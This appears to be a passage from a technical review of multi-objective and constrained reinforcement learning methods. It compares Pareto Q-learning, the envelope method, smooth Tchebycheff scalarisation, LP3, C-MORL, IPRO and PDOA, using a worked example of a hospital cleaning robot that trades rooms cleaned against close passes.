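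The computation is still slow, even on random problems where each action led to at most two states. With 5 states, 2 actions and 3 time steps, the average run took 81 seconds. With 15 states, 4 actions and 7 time steps, the average was 17 hours, and the longest run took almost 28 hours on a single processor core. Pareto Q-learning would probably be faster because it stores average returns, while Röpke's method stores whole probability distributions of returns, but the sets in Pareto Q-learning multiply in the same way.

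Storing distributions can preserve safe policies that would be deleted if only averages were compared. Suppose one policy cleans 10 rooms with exactly 5 close passes on every shift, and another cleans 10 rooms with either 8 close passes or none, each half of the time. The second averages 4 close passes, so it dominates the first, and Pareto Q-learning deletes the first. A hospital that wants at most 5 close passes on every shift then loses the policy it needs. Röpke found a similar loss in an experiment. For a person who judges each episode by the product of its two objectives, the best policy on the Pareto front scored 34.87 on average, while a policy that the front leaves out scored 49.59.

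Like linear programming, these methods all need an entry for each state and action, so they can't be used for a robot with a camera. Van Moffaert and Nowé suggested replacing each stored set with a fitted curve, or a surface if there are three objectives. Later neural networks took the preference weights as input and produced the values for one trade-off at a time.

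## From 2019: networks that take preference weights as input

Deep Q-learning replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, which can generalise to states not seen in training. Training a separate network for every trade-off would take a lot of computation, so researchers added the preference weights to the input. The resulting conditioned network takes a state $s$ and weights $w$ and outputs a vector $Q(s,a,w)$ for each action $a$. This vector estimates the agent's return on each objective if it takes action $a$ and then acts optimally for $w$. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum, $w^\top Q(s,a,w)$.

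The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a return and a cost, weights $w_r$ and $w_c$ are equivalent to a penalty of $\lambda = w_c/w_r$ per unit of cost, so weights of 5/9 and 4/9 give the penalty of 0.8 at which policies A and C tie. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws new weights at random. Afterwards, a person enters the weights they want, and the agent acts on them without further training.

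The network produces one vector for each choice of weights, so it has no sets of vectors to match up. This works with random transitions because a weighted sum of averages is the average of the weighted sums. The best action in one ward therefore doesn't depend on what the robot does in another. If each close pass subtracts 1 from the score, the cautious option scores 5 in the busy ward and the less cautious one scores 1. In the quiet ward, the less cautious option scores 14 and the cautious one scores 5. Applying the limit separately in these two wards gave a poor result, but choosing the higher score in each now gives the good combination of 12.5 rooms and 3 close passes.

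### Sharing experience between weights

In 2016, Mossalam and colleagues trained networks in a loop that picked one set of weights after another. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a single network for all weights. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward vector $r$, the update moves $Q(s,a,w)$ towards the target

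$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^\star,w), \qquad a^\star = \arg\max_{a'} w^\top Q(s',a',w).$$

This is ordinary Q-learning, except that the weighted sum picks the next action and the target then uses that action's whole vector.

Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, changed the target. In their envelope method, the maximum runs over other weights as well as over actions:

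$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^\star,w^\star), \qquad (a^\star,w^\star) = \arg\max_{a',\,w'} w^\top Q(s',a',w').$$

The score still uses $w$, the weights that the algorithm is currently training. The other weights $w'$ only supply more candidate vectors.

Suppose that, partway through training, the network has swapped its estimates for two sets of weights. For weights of 0.7 on return and 0.3 on cost, it gives the vector of C, with 2 rooms and no close passes. For weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it gives the vector of A, with 10 rooms and 10 close passes. When the earlier method updates the values for 0.7 and 0.3, it uses only C's vector, which scores 1.4. The envelope method compares this with A's vector, which scores 4 at the same weights, and uses A's instead. For weights of 0.3 and 0.7, it likewise uses C's vector, which scores 0.6, instead of A's, which scores −4. The earlier method would have to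 learn each policy again under the right weights, even though the network already contains both.

One step of experience can train the network for many preferences, because the next state and the reward vector depend on the agent's action but not on the weights it was following. The envelope method draws one set of weights for each episode, and the agent usually takes the best action for those weights and occasionally a random one. The algorithm stores each step as $(s, a, r, s')$, without the weights. For each update, it draws a batch of stored steps and a fresh batch of weights, then computes a target for every pair, so 32 steps and 16 sets of weights give 512 targets. The search over $w'$ covers only the weights in the batch, since searching all possible weights is infeasible.

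The wider search can also overestimate values, because the maximum of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, and here it includes estimates made for other weights. If the network underestimates the penalty for an action under one set of weights, the error can spread to other weights.

### The loss and the convergence theorem

Yang and colleagues train the network with two losses:

$$L_A = \lVert y - Q(s,a,w)\rVert^2, \qquad L_B = \big|\,w^\top y - w^\top Q(s,a,w)\,\big|.$$

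$L_A$ compares whole vectors, and $L_B$ compares only their weighted sums. The front consists of many separate solutions, which makes $L_A$ uneven and hard to minimise by itself. The algorithm therefore minimises $(1-\kappa)L_A + \kappa L_B$ and slowly raises $\kappa$ from 0 to 1. Early training brings the estimates close to returns that the agent can obtain, and later training pulls them towards better weighted sums.

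The network can predict the wrong safety cost even when $L_B$ is zero. With equal weights, a target of 6 rooms and 5 close passes has a weighted sum of 0.5. A prediction of 3 rooms and 2 close passes has the same sum, so $L_B$ is zero although the network predicts 3 too few close passes. Once $\kappa$ reaches 1, the loss no longer corrects such errors. The reliable way to find a policy's safety cost is to run the policy and count the close passes.

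The convergence theorem concerns an idealised version of the update. Yang and colleagues define the distance between two value functions as the largest difference in their weighted sums,

$$d(Q,Q') = \sup_{s,a,w} \big|\,w^\top\big(Q(s,a,w) - Q'(s,a,w)\big)\big|,$$

and prove that one round of exact updates shrinks this distance at least by the factor $\gamma$. The optimal values don't change under the update, so repeated rounds approach them from any bounded starting point. The proof assumes a discount below 1, preferences that are weighted sums, exact averages over next states, and a maximum over all actions and all weights. A network trained on sampled steps and a few sampled weights does not meet these conditions, so the theorem gives a reason for the design but no guarantee about a trained network.

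Even the idealised result applies only to weighted sums. Yang and colleagues note that the limit may differ from the optimal values where two solutions tie, and they count either solution as optimal. When A and C tie, choosing one over the other changes the number of close passes by ten.

### The experiments with the envelope method

The clearest test is a game called Fruit Tree Navigation. The agent starts at the root of a binary tree and turns left or right at each level until it reaches a leaf, where it collects a fruit with random amounts of six nutrients. Every leaf is the best choice for some weights. A tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, so the network has to learn 64 policies. Yang and colleagues measure a coverage ratio, which combines the share of the agent's solutions that are optimal with the share of optimal solutions that it finds, and equals 1 when both shares are 100%. They also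 measure how far the agent's weighted sum falls short of the best possible, averaged over random weights.

| Task and measure | Method of Abels and colleagues | Envelope method |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, coverage ratio | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit tree, average relative shortfall | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Restaurant booking dialogues, average weighted sum | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario, average weighted sum | 163 | 321 |

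Each number is an average over five training runs. The envelope method's advantage is statistically significant on all three tasks. In Super Mario, which has five objectives, the results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 78 and 147. On the fruit tree, both methods were close to optimal at depth 5 and got worse at depth 7, where the tree has 128 leaves.

Yang and colleagues also tested the two methods on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a convex front, where their coverage was nearly equal, at 0.994 and 0.989. In the standard version, linear scalarisation had found only the two extreme policies. Weighted sums can also select every leaf of the fruit tree, so these two tests show how well a network learns policies that weights can select, but don't include any that weights miss.

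In another experiment, the trained agent searched for the weights itself, using only a single score for each episode to find the ones that raised it most. On the fruit tree, where the score counted one nutrient, the agent put at least 75% of the weight on the right nutrient after 15 episodes in the cases with complete results. It did less well on Super Mario, where the largest weight was on the wrong objective after 100 episodes in two of the five versions of the game, including one that rewarded only defeating enemies. Such an error could matter a great deal if one of the objectives were a safety cost.

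### A network that generates policies

A single network uses mostly the same parameters for every preference, and training it for one can make it worse for another. In *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give each preference its own policy network. A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's parameters, takes the preference weights and generates the policy. New preference weights still require no further training.

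Hypernetworks are unstable to train, so Liu and colleagues blend the generated parameters $\phi(w)$ with a second set $\theta_1$ that all preferences share:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\phi(w).$$

They choose $\alpha$ by trying several values on each benchmark. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the full method reached a hypervolume of 8.63 million, compared with 1.39 million using the generated parameters alone, without the blend.

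Across five simulated robots with two objectives each, the method had the best average hypervolume rank of eight methods, at 1.8. PD-MORL, which uses a single conditioned network, came next at 2.7. The ranks exaggerate the difference. The method's hypervolume was 15% higher than PD-MORL's on Ant, but within 1% on the walking, running and swimming robots. On the hopping robot, an evolutionary algorithm beat both. Liu and colleagues also prove that their model has a larger capacity than PD-MORL, so it can represent a wider range of functions, but this does not ensure that training finds better policies.

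In their fruit tree experiments, Liu and colleagues report that the envelope method found only one policy at depth 6, which contradicts the coverage of 0.987 that Yang and colleagues measured. Differences in training or evaluation might explain the contradiction. However, Liu and colleagues also report exactly the same hypervolume at depth 5 for all three methods they compare, although two reportedly found one policy and the third found several. Each additional undominated policy should normally increase the hypervolume, so the fruit tree comparison is weak evidence for the hypernetwork.

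The hypernetwork is also trained on weighted sums, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. No matter how many policies it can represent, its training never rewards it for producing one like B.

### Using a weight to meet a limit

Suppose the hospital has a perfectly trained conditioned network and wants at most 5 close passes on average. It starts with a penalty of 0.7 for close passes and measures an average of 10, so it raises the penalty. The average is still 10 at a penalty of 0.79 but drops to 0 at 0.81. Smaller adjustments don't help, because the average jumps as the penalty passes 0.8. No single penalty gives an average of 5, so the hospital has to settle for C, although B would clean twice as many rooms within the limit.

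Small errors in the network can make the jump dangerous. If the network overestimates A's return by one room, or 10%, A's score becomes $11 - 10\lambda$, which stays above C's score of 2 until $\lambda$ reaches 0.9. A hospital that sets $\lambda$ to 0.85 to get C then gets A instead, which makes 10 close passes, twice the limit, while C makes none.

Most real tasks have many more policies, so unsafe behavior usually falls in several smaller steps as the safety weight rises. The size of the steps depends on the task, and the hospital can't tell from the weights where they occur. The weights also depend on the units used to measure reward. If the hospital counts beds instead of rooms, with four beds to a room, the jump moves from a weight of 0.8 to 3.2. A weight that was safe in one ward may therefore be unsafe in another where the rewards are larger.

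One alternative is to store separate policies instead of one conditioned network. In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2024) keep a population of policies and improve each one in a direction that raises all objectives at once. They argue that users can easily pick out the policies that meet safety constraints from the finished set. If the set contains B, the hospital can measure its cost once and use it, without finding weights for it. With a conditioned network, the hospital has to choose which weights to try and measure the cost for each, and it could miss something important between them.

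### A smoothed measure of the largest shortfall

Plain Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall, can select B where weighted sums can't. Qiu and colleagues prove that varying its weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, even if policies must be deterministic. However, it may also select a dominated policy that ties with a better one. Suppose a fourth policy cleans 2 rooms, like C, but makes 3 close passes. With weights of 0.35 on return and 0.65 on cost, the fourth policy and C both have a largest weighted shortfall of 2.8, because both are 8 rooms short of the best return, so the 3 needless close passes make no difference.

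Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation counts every shortfall but gives the largest ones the most influence. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, write it as a score to maximise:

$$u(f,w) = -\tau \log \sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(I_k - f_k)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $f_k$ is the policy's expected value on objective $k$, and $I_k$ is a reference value at least as good as any policy can achieve. The smoothing parameter $\tau$ is positive, and the score approaches the plain version as $\tau$ goes to zero. The 3 close passes now add to the sum, so C beats the fourth policy. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with the smooth version, one can tell from the weights whether a solution is Pareto optimal or only ties with a better one on some objectives.

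The following table shows the calculation for equal weights, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. The reference values are 10 rooms and no close passes.

| Policy | Weighted shortfalls (return, cost) | Plain version | Smooth, τ = 1 | Smooth, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5 | 5 | 5.01 | 9.74 |
| B | 3, 2.5 | 3 | 3.47 | 9.68 |
| C | 4, 0 | 4 | 4.02 | 9.13 |

The smooth version still selects B with $\tau = 1$, but with $\tau = 10$ it selects C, as a weighted sum would, because heavy smoothing makes the score almost linear. Too much smoothing therefore brings back the original problem if policies must be deterministic.

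If the robot may mix A and C, the smooth score picks out one particular mixture for each choice of weights. With $\tau = 1$, the weights give these averages:

| Weight on return | Cost with a weighted sum | Cost with the smooth score | Return with the smooth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 5/9 | anything from 0 to 10 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
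| 0.70 | 10 | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The hospital can now approach an average of 5 close passes per shift by trying weights between 0.5 and 0.6. It still can't enter 5 directly as a limit, and the limit holds only on average. For example, at equal weights the robot averages 4.2 close passes per shift because it follows A, which has 10, on 42% of shifts.

### Why the outcome changes continuously

Kubo and colleagues prove that this behaviour holds for all discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, provided that policies may randomise and every weight is above zero. In these problems, the achievable value vectors form a convex polytope. Maximising $u$ is the same as minimising the sum inside the logarithm, and each term of that sum is strictly convex in its own objective. The sum therefore has exactly one minimum on the polytope, so each choice of weights determines exactly one value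 vector, although several policies may achieve it. This vector is also Pareto optimal, because improving any objective raises $u$.

They also prove the converse, that every vector on the Pareto front is the solution for some choice of positive weights. Trying all the weights therefore reaches the entire front, including points on a flat face that weighted sums cannot distinguish.

The continuity theorem bounds how far the solution $J^w$ can move when the weights change. If every weight is at least $\delta$ and the reference values are strictly better than anything achievable, then

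$$\lVert J^{w} - J^{w'} \rVert \le \frac{U}{\mu}\,\lVert w - w' \rVert, \quad \mu = \Big(\frac{\delta}{\tau}\Big)^{2} e^{\delta\alpha/\tau}, \quad U = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\tau}\Big)e^{\beta/\tau}.$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the smallest gap between a reference value and the best achievable value, and $\beta$ is the largest possible shortfall. The theorem rules out sudden jumps, but the bound is very loose. For the hospital, with $\tau = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and reference values one unit better than the best achievable values, $U/\mu$ is about 65 million. The actual change in the table is far smaller, with the cost moving by about 1.5 when the weight moves by 0.1. A safety engineer would have to measure the costs, rather than rely on the bound, to decide how finely to test the weights.

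To compute the solution, Kubo and colleagues repeatedly turn the smooth score into a weighted sum. The current weight of objective $k$ is the slope of $u$ at the policy's present value vector $J$:

$$g_k = w_k\,\frac{\exp\big(w_k(I_k-J_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(w_j(I_j-J_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

An objective that is far behind gets a large weight. With equal preferences and $\tau = 1$, the weight on close passes is 148 if the robot is following A and only 0.02 if it is following C. If the algorithm switched to the best policy for each new weight, it would alternate between A and C, like the learner with the Lagrange multiplier. It avoids this by penalizing the difference between the new policy and the previous one, so the policy changes gradually. At the solution for equal preferences, the weight settles at exactly 0.8. A, C and all their mixtures tie at that weight, but the algorithm has already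 reached the mixture with the best smooth score.

Kubo and colleagues prove that the gap to the best score shrinks at least as fast as $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds. They also prove that the policy at every finite round varies continuously with the weights, provided the starting policy also does so and gives every action some probability. Both proofs assume exact calculation with known transition probabilities. In a small test with four states, two actions and 100 choices of weights, linear scalarisation found only the corners of the front, while the new algorithm also found points spread between them.

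### The neural version

The neural version consists of a conditioned policy network and a second network that estimates the value vectors. Kubo and colleagues do not prove that it keeps the properties of the exact algorithm. The neural version has to estimate the reference values from observed rewards, and the random weights used in training can come very close to zero, where the continuity bound no longer applies.

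The exact algorithm computes the weights $g_k$ once per round from the expected totals over the whole task. The neural version instead computes them from the estimated values in each state it trains on. An agent can safely judge each ward separately when the score is a weighted sum with fixed weights, but generally not when the score is non-linear. Computing the weights separately in each state therefore risks the mistake Vamplew and colleagues described, in which choices that look right in each state add up to a poor overall result.

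Kubo and colleagues still found an improvement when they compared six methods on eight tasks with discrete actions, using eight training runs of 2 million steps for each. Their full method had the best average rank for hypervolume, at 1.75, while linear scalarisation came last at 4.25. On expected utility, which averages the benefit to users with different preferences, their method ranked 3.12 and linear scalarisation 3.88, but the margins of error overlapped. A multi-policy method called C-MORL spread its solutions more evenly along the front.

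Kubo and colleagues used a simpler version for eight simulated robots with continuous actions, because the full update is hard to stabilize there. Among methods that learn without a model of the environment, it tied with a competitor called COLA on hypervolume, with an average rank of 2.00, and came slightly behind on expected utility. Among methods that learn a model, it ranked first on both measures. Average ranks reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, and none of these measures tests whether the cost changes smoothly with the weights, which a person adjusting them would rely on.

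Later work adds explicit safety limits to smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation. In the version described here, the weights are the only control, so a user with a safety limit has to search for weights that meet it.

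## From 2021: searching the front for a policy that meets a limit

A training algorithm can search for those weights itself. In *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2022), Huang, Abdolmaleki and colleagues treat the reward and each cost as separate objectives, and their algorithm learns which preference among them leads to a policy within the limits. They call the framework Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel, or LP3.

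The search can stay on the Pareto front because the front contains a best policy for every limit that can be met. Suppose policy $\pi$ earns the highest return possible at a cost of at most $d$, but another policy dominates it. The other policy's cost is no higher than $\pi$'s, so it also meets the limit and can't earn a higher return. It must therefore earn the same return at a lower cost. The lowest-cost policy with that return is equally good under the limit, and it lies on the front. Conversely, every policy on the front is a best policy for a limit equal to its own cost, because a policy that earned more at no higher cost would dominate it.

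A front that treats costs as objectives also includes policies that some users don't need. If the hospital allows 5 close passes and sees no benefit in having fewer, it doesn't need C, but C stays on the front because it has the fewest close passes. Some later methods avoid this by using only rewards to decide whether one policy dominates another.

### Learning preferences and policies together

One version of LP3 learns a set of policies with a conditioned network, as in the envelope method, but it learns a probability distribution over preferences instead of drawing them evenly. In each round, the algorithm draws a preference from this distribution and lets the agent act on it. It uses the experience to estimate the return and the cost separately, and improves the policy for that preference. It then shifts the distribution towards preferences whose policies meet the limits.

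The hospital's mixtures under the smooth score illustrate the last step. Weights on return of 0.40, 0.50, 5/9, 0.60 and 0.70 gave average costs of 2.8, 4.2, 5.0, 5.7 and 7.2. In this example, the limit is 5 and each weight starts with a probability of 20%. A simple stand-in for the real update multiplies each probability by $e^{-x}$ after every round, where $x$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After one round, the two weights that exceed the limit have probabilities of 14% and 3%. After five rounds, they have 1% between them, and the other three have 33% each. The algorithm then trains almost entirely on the three trade-offs that meet the limit, and the hospital can still choose among them.

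The framework does not specify how to update the preference or how to improve the policy for a given preference. If the policy maximises a weighted sum and the preference is a single weight updated by the usual multiplier rule, LP3 becomes the Lagrangian method. Huang and colleagues' main baseline, LP3 [LS] (for linear scalarisation), is a version of this kind.

Their own versions use MO-MPO, an earlier algorithm that doesn't add the objectives together. For each objective, MO-MPO calculates how the action probabilities should change to improve that objective alone, with a bound on the size of the change. It then trains one policy to match all the changes as closely as it can. The bounds set the preference, because an objective with a larger bound has more influence. Unlike weights, the bounds don't need adjusting if the hospital counts beds instead of rooms.

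### What LP3 achieved

The project page *solution quality* reports that LP3 with MO-MPO outperformed existing approaches on 7 of 9 continuous control tasks from three task suites. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how large the advantage was or how close each policy came to its limit. In one task, a simulated humanoid earns reward for walking in any direction, with a limit on the action norm, the overall size of its motor commands. This cost is a negative number, so higher is better. At the fairly easy limit of −2 per step, or −2,000 per episode, the Lagrangian version found policies about as good as those of MO-MPO.

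That comparison trained a separate policy for each limit. A second page, *Set of Policies*, covers finding all the good policies within a range of costs. Huang and colleagues trained a running humanoid with an action-norm limit of −3 per step, three times from different random starting points. Each run produced one network, which they tested at different quantiles of the learned preference distribution. They also trained a walking humanoid with four objectives, two of them constrained.

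As in Pareto Q-learning, none of these steps keeps the agent within the limit during training. LP3 has to run a preference's policy to determine whether it exceeds the limit, so it needs either a simulator or a setting where people can tolerate violations until training ends.

If a new limit is within the range that the set covers, the network needs only a new preference as input, but someone has to find that preference by measuring the cost at several quantiles. If the limit is outside the range, the algorithm has to train further, because it has moved its distribution away from the preferences for such limits and has trained the network little on them recently.

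### C-MORL: filling the gaps with constrained steps

Every policy on the front is the best answer for some limit, so an algorithm can also build the front by solving constrained problems with many different limits. The classical method divides the possible values into a grid and solves one problem per cell, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of objectives. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the grid with a two-stage method called C-MORL.

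In the first stage, C-MORL trains a few policies in parallel, each with its own fixed preference weights. With two objectives, for example, six policies can cover weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Later training does not use these weights.

The second stage looks for gaps. For each undominated policy, C-MORL takes the distance between its two neighbours on each objective, divides it by the full range of that objective, and adds up the results. A large total means that the policy lies in a sparse part of the front. The algorithm selects the policies with the largest totals and extends each of them in every direction, by improving one objective $l$ while limiting the loss on the others:

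$$\max_{\pi} G_l^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i^{\pi} \ge \beta\, G_i^{\pi_r} \ \text{ for every } i \ne l.$$

Here $G_i^{\pi}$ is the expected return of $\pi$ on objective $i$, and $\pi_r$ is the policy from the previous step. With $\beta = 0.9$, the best setting in a test on a four-legged robot, each step may lower the return on the other objectives by up to 10%.

The rule assumes positive returns. If the hospital scores 10 close passes as −10, 0.9 times the score is −9, so the rule requires an improvement instead of allowing a loss. The hospital can avoid this by counting close passes avoided out of 10. Starting from C, with 2 rooms and 10 passes avoided, the first step must keep at least 9 avoided. The robot can use A on 10% of its shifts, which raises the average to 2.8 rooms. The second step must keep at least 8.1 avoided and raises the average to 3.5 rooms. Successive steps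 produce a series of mixtures between C and A.

These constraints help explore the front, but they can't replace the hospital's own limit. Each one is relative to the previous step, so the losses accumulate. After seven steps the robot averages 5.2 close passes, exceeding a limit of 5, even though no step gave up more than 10% of the passes still avoided. Small steps can also miss a policy. If only A, B and C exist and mixtures are not allowed, no permitted step from A or C can reach B. The step from C would give up half of the avoided passes at once.

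To solve each constrained step, Liu and colleagues add a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; G_l^{\pi} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \ne l} \log\big(G_i^{\pi} - \beta\, G_i^{\pi_r}\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the policy approaches a constraint, so the barrier keeps the solution within the limits. A larger $t$ weakens the barrier and lets the policy come closer to the edge, but takes more computation. With $n$ objectives, Liu and colleagues prove that the result is within $(n-1)/t$ of the best possible. For three objectives and $t = 20$, that is 0.1. The theorem requires bounded rewards, a strictly safe policy, and an optimal policy that is also strictly within the limits. The last condition often fails because the best policy under a limit often reaches it exactly, as the half-and-half mixture of A and C does. The theorem also covers only a single step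 and doesn't bound how much of the front the steps leave undiscovered.

C-MORL had the highest average hypervolume on all ten tasks and the highest expected utility on nine. Liu and colleagues claim that it improves hypervolume by up to 35% over the best existing methods, but in their main results the largest margin over the strongest competitor is about 18%, on a hopping robot with three objectives. The margin is only 0.3% on the fruit tree task and 1% on a four-legged robot with two objectives, both well within the variation between runs.

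C-MORL is most useful when there are many objectives, because its running time grows only linearly with their number. On a building-heating task with nine objectives, three of the five competing methods failed to finish within 100 hours, and C-MORL's hypervolume was 9% above the better of the other two.

None of these scores measures whether a person can find a policy that meets a safety limit. C-MORL stores each policy with its estimated returns, and for new preference weights it picks the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. That rule would never pick B, even if B were stored. For a new limit, the hospital should instead filter the stored policies by cost, as it would with Pareto Q-learning's finished table. This takes no training, but if the best policy for the limit falls in a gap between stored policies, the hospital has to accept a more cautious stored policy or run more constrained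 steps.

### Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation: ruling out the rest

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), an algorithm that keeps track of where undiscovered policies could still be, as well as the policies it has found. IPRO first finds the best and worst achievable values on each objective, which define a box that contains the entire front. It then repeatedly picks a point in the box, called a referent, and uses a solver to look for a policy that is strictly better than the referent on every objective.

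If the solver returns a policy, the algorithm can discard every point in the box that the policy dominates. It can also discard every point strictly better than the policy on all objectives, because the solver would otherwise have returned a better policy. If the solver finds no policy, the algorithm discards every point strictly better than the referent.

For the hospital's three deterministic policies, the box runs from 2 to 10 rooms and from 10 close passes to none. IPRO finds A and C at the start, when it looks for the best value on each objective, and then needs three queries:

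| More rooms than | Fewer close passes than | Solver's answer | Greatest possible distance to an undiscovered policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any query) | | | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | B | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | none | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | none | 0 |

The second query shows that no deterministic policy cleans more than 4 rooms with fewer than 10 close passes, which training for a single limit of 9 did not show. The hospital therefore gains nothing by choosing a limit of 9 instead of 5.

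The last column comes from a theorem. Let $V$ be the value vectors found so far, and let $U$ be the corners that bound the unexplored regions from above. Röpke and colleagues prove that every vector on the true front is within

$$\max_{u \in U}\ \min_{v \in V}\ \lVert u - v \rVert_\infty$$

of a vector already found, where the distance is the largest difference on any single objective. The bound never increases, and the algorithm stops when it falls below a tolerance $\tau$ that the user sets. Someone who stops early still knows how much could be missing.

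IPRO can need many queries, each of which is a reinforcement learning problem. If the box is $N_j$ tolerances wide on objective $j$, IPRO needs at most $\prod_j N_j - \prod_j (N_j - 1)$ queries. For the hospital's box and a tolerance of 1, that is $80 - 63 = 17$. For a box ten tolerances wide on every objective, the maximum is 19 queries with two objectives, 271 with three and 3,439 with four.

### The solver behind the bound

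The theorem assumes that the solver returns an optimal policy whenever one exists beyond the referent, or at least beyond it by the tolerance, and reports failure only when none does. One way to build such a solver is to maximise the sum of all objectives, with the referent as a lower limit on each. For the second query in the table and a tolerance of 1, this means maximising rooms minus close passes among policies with at least 5 rooms and at most 9 close passes. Linear programming can solve this exactly for randomised policies in a known environment with finitely many states, but the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies that may use memory, which are the ones Röpke and colleagues are most interested in.

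They therefore use neural networks in their experiments. A network can fail to find a policy that exists, so the bound is only an estimate, rather than the guarantee that an exact solver would give. If training missed B on the first query, IPRO would discard the whole box and report a distance of 0. Röpke and colleagues add a repair step. When a later policy lies in a region that the algorithm had already ruled out, IPRO goes back to the faulty query, corrects it and replays the later ones. But this only repairs errors that a later policy exposes. In the example there would be no later query, so the hospital would never learn about B.

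The practical solver maximises the smallest weighted gain over the referent. To break ties, it adds a small multiple of the sum of the gains to this objective. Röpke and colleagues combined the solver with three standard learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, and compared the results with those of methods designed for particular kinds of problem. The table gives the distance between the final set and the farthest policy it missed, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

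| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS (weighted sums) | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope method (weighted sums) | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

Deep Sea Treasure has the dented front that weighted sums can't cover, and IPRO with PPO or DQN found all of it in every run. Minecart, in which a cart collects two kinds of ore while saving fuel, has random outcomes and a front without dents. This suits weighted sums, which did best there. Reacher has four objectives, one for each ball that a robot arm should stay close to. IPRO did best on it with PPO and A2C but poorly with DQN. The DQN version evaluates actions by the reward the agent has collected so far, although the goal depends on the expected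 reward.

Röpke and colleagues built their reference front from the policies that the compared methods had found, so the measure can't detect a policy that every method missed. IPRO also needed more experience than most of its competitors because it learns one policy per query, while they learn many at once. It saves some of this experience by reusing one network across queries, with the referent as an input.

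If the hospital changes its limit after training, it can look up the best stored policy that meets the new limit. The remaining corners show how much better an undiscovered policy could be, provided the solver's results were correct. If the possible gain is large enough, the hospital can run another query in that region, which requires more training.

### Inferring the preference from demonstrations

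All these methods require someone to state a limit or a preference in numbers. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to choose examples of the behaviour they want. For instance, a car maker can select recordings of cautious driving without knowing which weights produce it. Their method, Preference Distribution Offline Adaptation (PDOA), also learns entirely from recorded data, so training puts no one at risk.

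First, PDOA trains a conditioned network on the recordings, with each cost as an additional objective. At deployment, someone supplies a small set of demonstrations, by default 128 steps from two episodes, and PDOA looks for the preference weights that explain them best. Weights score highly if the network, given those weights, would probably choose the demonstrated actions, and if its value estimates fit the demonstrated rewards and next states. Keeping the network fixed, PDOA uses 1,000 gradient updates to fit a normal distribution to the plausible weights, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each objective.

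A few demonstrations can't determine the weights exactly, and a weight on cost that is too low leads to a policy that breaks the limit. For constrained objectives, Lin and colleagues therefore replace the mean with a higher value:

$$b_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big)}{\alpha},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This value is the average of the upper part of the distribution, after dropping the lowest $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the setting for the safety experiments, it is about half a standard deviation above the mean. With more demonstrations $\sigma_i$ shrinks, and so does the margin.

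For the hospital, suppose the algorithm estimates a mean weight of 0.44 on cost and 0.56 on return, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Without the margin, the penalty per close pass is $0.44/0.56 = 0.79$, just below the 0.8 at which the robot switches from policy A to policy C, so it follows A and makes 10 close passes. The margin raises the weight on cost to 0.46 and the penalty to 0.82, so the robot follows C and makes none. If the estimated weight on cost had been 0.41, the margin would have raised the penalty only to 0.73, and the robot would still follow A.

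Lin and colleagues justify the method by stating that a constrained problem is uniquely equivalent to a weighted sum with the right multipliers. The two problems have the same optimal value, but the tie between A and C at a penalty of 0.8 shows that this does not ensure safety. Demonstrations also leave the limit uncertain, because an episode with 2 close passes is consistent with any limit of 2 or more.

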